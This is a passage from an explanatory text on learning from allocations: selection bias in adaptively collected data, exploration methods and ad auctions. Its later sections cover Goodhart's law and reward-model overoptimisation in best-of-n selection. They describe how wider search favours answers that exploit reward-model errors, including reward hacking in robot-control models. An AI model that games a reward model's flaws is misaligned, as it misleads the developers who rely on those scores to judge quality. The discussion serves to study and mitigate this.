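A system like Facebook's, with a flexible model and hundreds of millions of notifications, has less to gain from decision-focused training and can test new policies directly. A refugee agency with a few thousand records has more reason to consider an inference-aware policy, if its past placements were random enough to evaluate that policy. Lower bounds suit planners for whom a bad outcome is much worse than a missed opportunity.

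## Learning from the responses an allocation produces

Most allocation systems run repeatedly, and planners retrain the response model on the latest responses, which come only from the pairs that earlier allocations chose. The system tends to choose pairs that the model overestimates, observe disappointing results and lower the estimates. It leaves out pairs that the model underestimates, so it collects no data that could raise those estimates.

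### Two hospitals and six donors

Suppose two hospitals both have a true response rate of 50%, a high figure that lets us follow the process with very few donors. The planner notifies one donor about each hospital. Every further donor hears about the hospital with the higher observed rate, and a coin toss settles ties. These are the exact averages over all possible sequences of responses:

| Donors so far | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Average of the two |
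|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 62% | 14% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 14% | 37% |

The hospital with the higher estimate keeps receiving donors, so its estimate moves towards the truth. The other hospital's estimate cannot recover while that hospital receives no donors. If the leading hospital gets enough unlucky responses, its estimate falls below the other one and stops being updated too. After six donors, the average estimate is 13 points too low.

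In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, each option's observed average tends to be too low. A better record must never make an option less likely to be selected, and the results of an option that is not selected must not affect the choice among the others.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias for a given option:

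bias = −Cov(observed average, number of observations) / expected number of observations.

An option with a high average gets more observations, so the covariance is positive and the bias negative. But Shin and colleagues point out that this result applies to an option picked in advance. The estimate for whichever option looks best can still be too high, like the 59% in the table. An allocation's forecast can therefore be too high even though the model underestimates the average edge.

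The bias does lasting harm when it makes a good option look bad. Suppose an established hospital has a known response rate of 4%, and the planner tries a new one with 100 notifications. If the new hospital's true rate is 5%, it has a 26% chance of getting three responses or fewer, in which case it looks worse than the established hospital and the planner never tries it again. If its true rate is 3%, it has an 18% chance of getting five or more and looking better, but further notifications will correct that estimate.

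Shrinkage does not solve this problem. With the earlier prior, equivalent to 4 responses in 100, a record of 3 in 100 gives an estimate of 3.5%. This is still below 4%, so the new hospital gets no further notifications.

### Click predictions in advertising auctions

Online advertising has the same feedback loop. When advertisers pay per click, platforms commonly rank advertisements by bid multiplied by predicted click probability, which is the expected revenue from showing each one. If two advertisements have the same true click probability and the model overestimates only one of them by 20%, that one wins even when the other bids almost 20% more.

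The error can also change the price. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose two advertisers each bid $1 per click and both have a true click probability of 4%, but the model predicts 5% for the first. The first wins and pays $0.80 per click instead of the $1 that correct predictions would have given. *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, the bias is at least as large for the top-ranked advertisement as for the second, so winners get too large a discount. It also conjectures that honest bidding may no longer be the best strategy.

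Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, measured the selection effect for companies that bid for advertising space on behalf of many advertisers. Overestimates there lead to bids that are too high. The researchers trained a neural network on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, selected the test cases with the highest predictions and compared predicted with actual clicks. They repeated this 40 times. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded the actual click rate:

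| Correction | Top 2% of predictions | Top 10% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Standard recalibration (four methods) | 1.6% to 2.3% | 1.8% to 2.0% |
| Variance adjustment | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Both | 0.9% to 1.6% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

The variance adjustment is a form of shrinkage. Fan and colleagues train the network twice with different random seeds and measure the variance of its predictions between the two runs. They divide this by the variance of the predictions across advertisements and pull every prediction towards the average by the resulting fraction, working on the log-odds scale. For example, if the fraction is a tenth and the average log-odds is −3, an advertisement with log-odds of −2 moves to −2.1, and its predicted click probability falls from 11.9% to 10.9%.

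On its own, the adjustment brought the average error close to zero, but with standard errors of about half a percentage point. It preserves the ranking, so it corrects the bids without changing which advertisements the company selects. The researchers altered the test data to resemble a wider pool of candidates, but every advertisement in it had already been displayed, so the dataset cannot be used to measure the prediction errors for advertisements that never won a slot.

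Recalibrating on displayed advertisements has a further problem, because changing the predictions changes which advertisements appear. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, show that some natural kinds of calibration can be impossible for this reason. For example, suppose the model gives an advertisement the same prediction for all searches. In half of them, it faces weak competition and has a true click probability of 6%. In the other half, it needs a prediction of at least 5% to win, and its true click probability is 2%. If the model predicts 6%, the advertisement wins every search and 4% of viewers click. If the platform then lowers the prediction to 4% to match, the advertisement wins only the first half, where 6% click. No prediction matches the click rate it produces, because any prediction of at least 5% leads to a rate of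 4%, and any lower prediction that still wins leads to a rate of 6%.

McMahan and Muralidharan find that if bids and searches contain almost no information about click probabilities beyond that in the predictions, calibration is achievable and makes the auction as efficient as possible. In the example, the model would need to distinguish the two kinds of search.

### Three ways to explore

The remedy for underestimated options is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a pair that does not look best to learn about it. The standard methods come from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a planner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. With small changes, these methods also work for allocations that choose many edges at once.

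The simplest method is to assign a fixed share of people at random. Suppose the best of ten hospitals has a response rate of 5.5%, the others have 4%, and the planner already favours the best one. Sending 5% of notifications to random hospitals loses about 0.7 of the 55 responses expected per 1,000 notifications. But each hospital gets only 5 random notifications per 1,000, so it takes 200,000 notifications in total to give every hospital 1,000 random ones. The loss also never falls, because the method keeps testing hospitals after their low response rates are well established.

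If places are limited, the planner can compute the plug-in allocation, pick 5% of the people at random and shuffle their places among them. This keeps within every capacity, as long as the shuffled pairs are all feasible.

Thompson sampling explores more where the uncertainty is greater. For each edge, the planner draws a random value from the posterior distribution of its weight, then runs the usual optimiser on the draws. With the earlier prior, the draw for the new hospital, which has 3 responses in 100 notifications, is higher than the draw for the established hospital about 31% of the time. If the new hospital's true rate is 3%, this exploration initially loses about 3 responses per 1,000 notifications, and the loss shrinks as the hospital accumulates data. If its true rate is 5%, the exploration gains about 3 responses per 1,000 from the start.

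When many donors are allocated together, the planner should make separate draws for each donor to divide the batch among hospitals, because making one draw per hospital for the whole batch sends every donor to the same hospital. The planner should also forecast the allocation's value from the posterior means, because the optimiser tends to select high draws just as it tends to select estimates that are too high.

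The third method, upper confidence bounds (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, the opposite of the cautious lower bounds in the previous section. Soboleva, Pudovikov and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits*, rank advertisements by their price per click multiplied by

S/N + √(1.5 ln t / N),

where S is the number of clicks, t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of views, adjusted for how likely users are to notice each position. They prove that the total revenue lost through learning grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

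The guarantee gives little information about the early rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the bonus for an advertisement with 100 views is 37 percentage points, which is far larger than any difference between click probabilities of a few per cent. Working systems therefore need a much smaller bonus. In an allocation, the planner can add the bonus to each edge weight and solve the same assignment problem. But UCB is deterministic, so if hospitals have no capacity limits, a whole batch of donors may go to one hospital with little data before any responses arrive.

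To limit short-term losses, Soboleva and colleagues propose exploring only in the less visible positions. On their platform, the top 8 of 30 positions account for about 42% of visibility. The existing model would mostly fill those 8, and UCB would fill the rest. An advertisement that does well lower down can move up once its click rate is known precisely enough. However, the rule for the top positions then uses the higher of the model's prediction and the observed rate, which reintroduces some upward bias.

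### Measuring the cost of exploration

Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, measured what was lost by using Thompson sampling on the gaming platform Roblox. Advertisers there upload several versions of each advertisement, called creatives. The new system makes a shortlist for each campaign before a slower model predicts which creative suits the individual user. It starts from shrunken estimates, so a creative with no record begins with the rate for its campaign, the advertised game or the audience, whichever is the most specific with data. It then draws a value for each creative and shortlists those with the highest draws.

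The researchers replayed a few hundred logged requests, each with over 1,000 creatives on average. They compared predicted plays of the advertised games with those from picking one creative per campaign at random:

| Shortlist | Creatives per request | Gain in predicted plays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 600 | 2.8% |
| Highest draw, one per campaign | Just under 500 | 6.1% |
| Highest draws | 600 | 8.1% |
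| Highest posterior means | 600 | 9.5% |
| All creatives | Over 1,000 | 18.4% |

Exploration reduced the gain by 1.4 percentage points, equivalent to about 1.3% fewer predicted plays. The replay left out any benefit from learning, because the draws could not affect later data. However, this model-based evaluation scored each shortlist by its highest prediction, so selection on noise probably inflates all the gains, especially the 18.4% for keeping every creative. Roblox deployed the system after an A/B test on live traffic.

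Thompson sampling does not always find the best option faster than splitting traffic evenly. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) compared the two in simulations based on a field test with AI-refined and human-made creatives. Each experiment had only three batches, and the first was always split evenly. The two methods were about equally likely to identify a winner, and the main benefit of Thompson sampling was a lower loss during the experiment. Increasing the number of AI-refined candidates from 10 to 30 mattered much more for finding a good one than the choice of method did.

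### When optimistic scores raise revenue

Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili's *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2026) studies an Android app store in a large Asian country that uses Thompson sampling in its auctions. When a user searches for a keyword, apps compete for one sponsored position. The store multiplies each app's bid by a random draw from the estimated distribution of its install probability, and the app with the highest result wins. The winner pays only if the user installs the app, and the store updates only the winner's record.

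The store gives each new advertisement a prior equivalent to one install in ten impressions, although the median new advertisement's true install rate is 0.13%. A new advertisement with no installs still has an average score of 1% after 90 impressions, and 0.2% after 490.

The researchers estimated install rates from six months of data and simulated other priors for 1,800 keywords, which had 5.18 million impressions in one week. The total value of installs to advertisers was highest with a prior mean of 0.2%. It changed little below that level, so modest exploration reduced it very little, if at all. With the store's actual prior mean of 10%, the value was about 5% lower than at 0.2%, but revenue was about 32% higher.

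The extra revenue comes mainly from newcomers that finish second. Suppose an established app bids $5 with a score of 2%, and the next highest bid multiplied by its score is 0.04. The established app wins and pays 0.04/0.02 = $2 per install. If a newcomer bids $2 with an inflated score of 4%, the figure to beat rises to 0.08, so the established app still wins but pays $4. Revenue rose most for keywords where the leading app was far ahead of the others.

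UCB raised revenue by about another 25% while giving newcomers the same 18% of impressions. Apps that rarely win keep a bonus for uncertainty, so their scores stay too high and keep pushing up the winner's price. A platform that profits from this has little reason to correct the overestimates. Rashid and colleagues suggest that regulators might treat very high priors as an abuse of the learning process. A blood donation system earns nothing from inflated scores, so the relevant result for its planner is the 5% loss in value from too much exploration.

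### Using the random assignments later

Exploration also makes later evaluation possible if the system records the probability of every assignment. Suppose a planner sends 5% of notifications to ten hospitals at random and the rest to the current favourite. Each of the other hospitals then has a 0.5% chance of selection, so inverse probability weighting (IPW) counts each response from one of them as 200. With a million notifications and a 4% response rate, the estimated value of always choosing that hospital would have a standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

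With Thompson sampling, the planner can estimate each option's selection probability by repeating the draws and the optimisation many times. As the evidence increasingly favours one option, the probabilities of selecting the others approach zero and their IPW weights grow very large, so it is useful to set a minimum probability for each option. UCB without added randomness gives every option a selection probability of 0 or 1, so IPW cannot correct for how the options were selected.

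The random draws also helped Rashid and colleagues estimate install rates for apps that would otherwise rarely have won. Their main estimates were simple averages. Results from Nie and colleagues suggest that such averages are slightly too low, because lucky apps won more impressions. The bias was probably small, since estimates that weighted for selection were very similar and 80% of the newcomers Rashid and colleagues tracked received at least 100 impressions.

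With little data, correcting the bias can increase the error. In simulations with 8 to 40 observations, Nie and colleagues found that weighting by selection probabilities gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the raw averages. They also found that modelling the selection rule explicitly removed at least 82% of the bias and usually reduced the error, but this method requires the planner to know the exact rule and add noise to the choices.

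### When the allocation changes the responses

All these methods assume that an option's response probability stays fixed while the system learns about it, but allocations can change that probability. Suppose two volunteers would each accept a trip with probability 10% if rested, but only 6% if they were also notified in the previous round. Sending every notification to the same volunteer yields about 6 acceptances per 100 rounds, while alternating yields about 10. A model that ignores recent contact would learn a rate of 6% for the volunteer notified every round and recommend the rested one, whose rate would also fall to 6% under repeated notifications.

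Random assignments alone do not fix this. An occasional random notification usually reaches a rested volunteer, so it measures the 10% rate, which is too high for a policy that contacts the same person every time. The model needs to include recent contact, and the planner needs to consider how each notification affects responses to later ones. Food rescue models such as Tang and colleagues' do this by letting each volunteer's state depend on past notifications. Facebook's 14-day gap between notifications is a simpler safeguard.

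Advertisers could also respond to the allocation by changing their bids. An established app facing an overestimated newcomer could bid less for a while, let the newcomer win until its score fell, and then return at a lower price. Rashid and colleagues found no sign in 92,750 hourly observations that apps lowered their bids after newcomers raised the apps' costs. When they fitted a bidding model that allowed for planning ahead, the best fit for 93.6% of the established apps was no planning.

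The simulations suggest that revenue would still rise with the prior even if the apps were extremely patient, though at the highest prior tested it would be about 9% lower than without such planning. A strong new competitor appeared about once every 70 auctions, so pushing down one rival's score would help only briefly. However, the bidding data cover only one week, in which 38% of the advertisers never changed their bid for a given keyword. Such a test would not capture advertisers who review their spending monthly or leave the platform because prices have risen.

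## Optimising other learned scores

Allocation by predicted response is one case of a general procedure in which a model scores candidates and a search picks the one with the highest score. Researchers have measured this procedure closely in language models, where one model can write thousands of answers to a question and a second model chooses among them. A candidate's score S is its true value V plus an error E. The true value of the chosen candidate depends on how V and E are distributed, and especially on how often very large errors occur.

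### When value and error are both normal

Suppose V and E are independent and normal with mean zero. Let λ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), the share of the score's variance that is due to true value. Then

average V among candidates with score S = λS.

To prove this, consider V − λS, the part of the true value that λS misses. Its covariance with S is Var(V) − λ(Var(V) + Var(E)), which is zero. Because V and S are jointly normal, zero covariance makes V − λS independent of S, so its mean is zero at every score. The factor λ is the α used for shrinkage.

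If V and E both have a variance of 1, λ is one half, and the search gives these averages:

| Candidates | Highest score | True value of that candidate | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search finds better candidates, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for this gap as σ√(1 − λ) m, where σ is the standard deviation of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that reflects true differences, and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The ten equal hospitals are the case λ = 0. On average, the winner's true value is √λ times that of the best candidate, so choosing by a score whose variance is half noise still achieves 71%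 of what a perfect score would.

### When large errors are more common

Normal distributions have light tails, which means that extreme values are very rare. To see what other errors do, suppose that half of all answers to a question are right, with V = 1, and half are wrong, with V = 0. The table shows the share of right answers among those with a given score, for four kinds of error:

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t | Normal, twice as spread out for wrong answers |
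|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% | Almost 0% |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, or 2 for wrong answers in the last column. The Laplace errors have a scale of 1, and the t errors have three degrees of freedom.)

A wrong answer needs one more point of error than a right answer to reach the same score. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score almost guarantees a right answer. Laplace errors become 2.7 times rarer with each extra point, however large they already are, so beyond a score of 1 the share of right answers stays the same. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 20 is nearly as common as an error of 19. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the share of right answers falls back towards 50%.

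In the last column, almost all extreme scores come from wrong answers, because only the errors in their scores are spread out enough to reach such values. The same effect could let hospitals with short records outrank a better hospital with a long one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove general versions of these four results for true values within fixed limits. The first three results require errors independent of true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar contrast for true values with no upper limit. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, that average returns to the average for all candidates.

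A small search may give no sign of this. Suppose V and E are standard normal again, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the scoring model that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its score:

| Candidates | Chance that none triggers the flaw | Winner's true value without the flaw | Winner's true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
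| 1,000 | 37% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger the flaw, and the winner is the one whose score the flaw raises most, regardless of that candidate's true value. Testing how well the model ranks random pairs would barely reveal the problem, because only 0.2% of pairs include a flawed score.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional form, the score is the true value plus error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. The optimizer's curse is an example.

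In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post that introduced the four categories, Garrabrant advises still choosing the highest score if the regressional form is the only problem. That is right for independent normal errors, but not for every kind of noise. With the t errors above, an answer that scores 2 is more likely to be right than one that scores 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful.

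In the extremal form, the search reaches candidates unlike those the model was trained on. For example, Bastani and colleagues' straight line fitted typical notifications well but was badly wrong for the most insistent one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

The causal form arises when the planner acts on something that was only correlated with value, such as the high response rate of the hospital whose past donors were unusually willing. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the score. An advertiser might write a misleading headline to raise an ad's predicted click rate, creating errors that were not in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

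*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it covers a great deal. The objection has some merit, because Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when somebody uses them for control. In the normal model, the relation between score and value stays the same however many candidates the search covers.

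### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Developers build a reward model by collecting pairs of answers from a language model, asking people which answer in each pair they prefer, and training a second model to score the preferred answers higher. Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no further training of the language model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

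Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an influential early measurement of this effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so a large "gold" reward model supplied the true values. The researchers trained smaller models on its preferences, selected answers with the small models and scored the winners with the gold model. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the language model's usual answers. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the average true value of the selected answer, relative to an unselected one, followed

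d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. That is a smaller extrapolation than it appears, because d increases only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The normal model accounts only for the first term, since the highest of n normal numbers grows, on average, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep giving them higher scores beyond the point where length helps. They acknowledge that other noise distributions could also produce a decline. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

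Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and did not yield a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows like the square root of either log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller.

In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so the gain cannot exceed that of choosing the best of 2M answers, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). Generating many more candidates than the data can distinguish adds no true value.

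To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true value each reward model achieved. The proposed formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. A formula with log M instead of √(log M) did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest model), so the exact form remains uncertain. Formulas proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly, since using 500 times as many comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%.

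Both experiments treat a gold model's scores as the truth, so they omit errors in the human judgements themselves.

### How often wider search makes answers worse

Gui and colleagues measured declines using questions whose answers a program can check. They prove that the average true value under best-of-n selection depends only on how often answers at each score rank are right. When n is 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model that ranks answers well overall can still select bad ones.

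They examined 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, answers in the top eighth of scores were right at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all on one set of programming tasks. On that set, one reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.0). Three others already did worse than random selection at n = 2, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32.

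Serious failures were therefore rare in this range. But a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 is unlikely to appear among 32, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating beyond the number of answers tested. In their simulations with t-distributed errors (30 degrees of freedom), the average true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

The distribution of scores alone is a poor guide to the risk. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 language-model answers with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was among those that did worse than random selection on the programming tasks. Scores can look normally distributed even when errors are larger for wrong answers, as in the last column of the earlier table. In Gui and colleagues' data,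 a measure of the spread of high scores did not help predict failures.

### Limiting the search or penalising unfamiliar answers

The simplest remedy is to limit n. When the highest-scoring answers were worse than average, Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half of the questions and measured its effect on the other half. For the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points (0.19 to 1.68). Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new check at identifying which combinations would benefit.

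Another remedy is to draw the winner at random, with a probability that rises with the score, so that one large error is less likely to decide the outcome. A version of this did almost as well as the limit in the same tests. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. In one error condition, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, and safety violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single degree of randomness was best for both measures under every kind of error.

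Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead apply pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger mistakes on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

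| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the source of the network's training questions. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so the penalty may have helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a bad score.

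Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, which is that the penalty moves badly formatted answers down the ranking. Among 1,000 answers to an arithmetic question, the answer that the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and did not state its result in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Rejecting badly formatted answers might achieve some of the same improvement with less computation.

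The language model also had only 3 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the two harder tests was very low. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K up to n = 256, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and four other reward models. How much a wider search harms accuracy evidently depends on the models, so developers need to test the combination they plan to use.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge selection by win rate, or how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison. By this standard, best-of-n selection is still vulnerable to reward-model errors, but they describe a variant that provably removes the problem under their assumptions.

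### Allocations and generated answers

As in allocation, shrinking every score by the same factor cannot change which generated answer scores highest, but Yu and colleagues' penalty can because it differs between answers. Gui and colleagues check the highest-scoring answers, which is similar to checking calibration on the pairs that an allocation chooses, since both test for errors among the options the search is likely to choose.

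However, allocations usually limit how far the search can go. If a donor has ten possible hospitals, the optimiser has only ten candidates for that donor, however fast the computer is. But an operator who wants 10,000 answers from a language model can pay to generate them. Training the model to produce high-scoring answers can take the search further, whereas best-of-n selection only picks from the answers the model already gives.

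Capacities also limit how many people a single error can affect. Suppose each of 1,000 donors would respond with probability 2% at one hospital and 4% elsewhere, but a model greatly overestimates the probability at the first hospital for all of them. With no capacity limit, every donor goes to that hospital and the planner gets 20 responses on average instead of 40. If the hospital can take only 100 donors, the planner still gets 38. When a reward model scores long answers too highly, there is no such limit, and the error can affect the answer to every question.

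Limiting the number of offers can have the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 donors have ten possible hospitals each, and ten of these 10,000 pairings have predictions that are far too high. If every donor gets a notification, about ten donors, or 1%, are sent to the wrong hospital. If the planner can send only ten notifications, most of them will go to the inflated pairings, because the planner now picks the ten highest predictions out of 10,000.

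Another advantage of allocation is that each chosen pairing produces a response, which the planner can use to correct the model. For generated answers, somebody has to judge quality unless a program can check it. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible gain from fresh judgements when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores. If the developers divide the training into k stages and retrain the reward model between stages, the final true value rises by an amount proportional to d log k, assuming that each stage behaves like the first. This retraining reduces the errors that appear as the answers change, but does not remove the regressional part.
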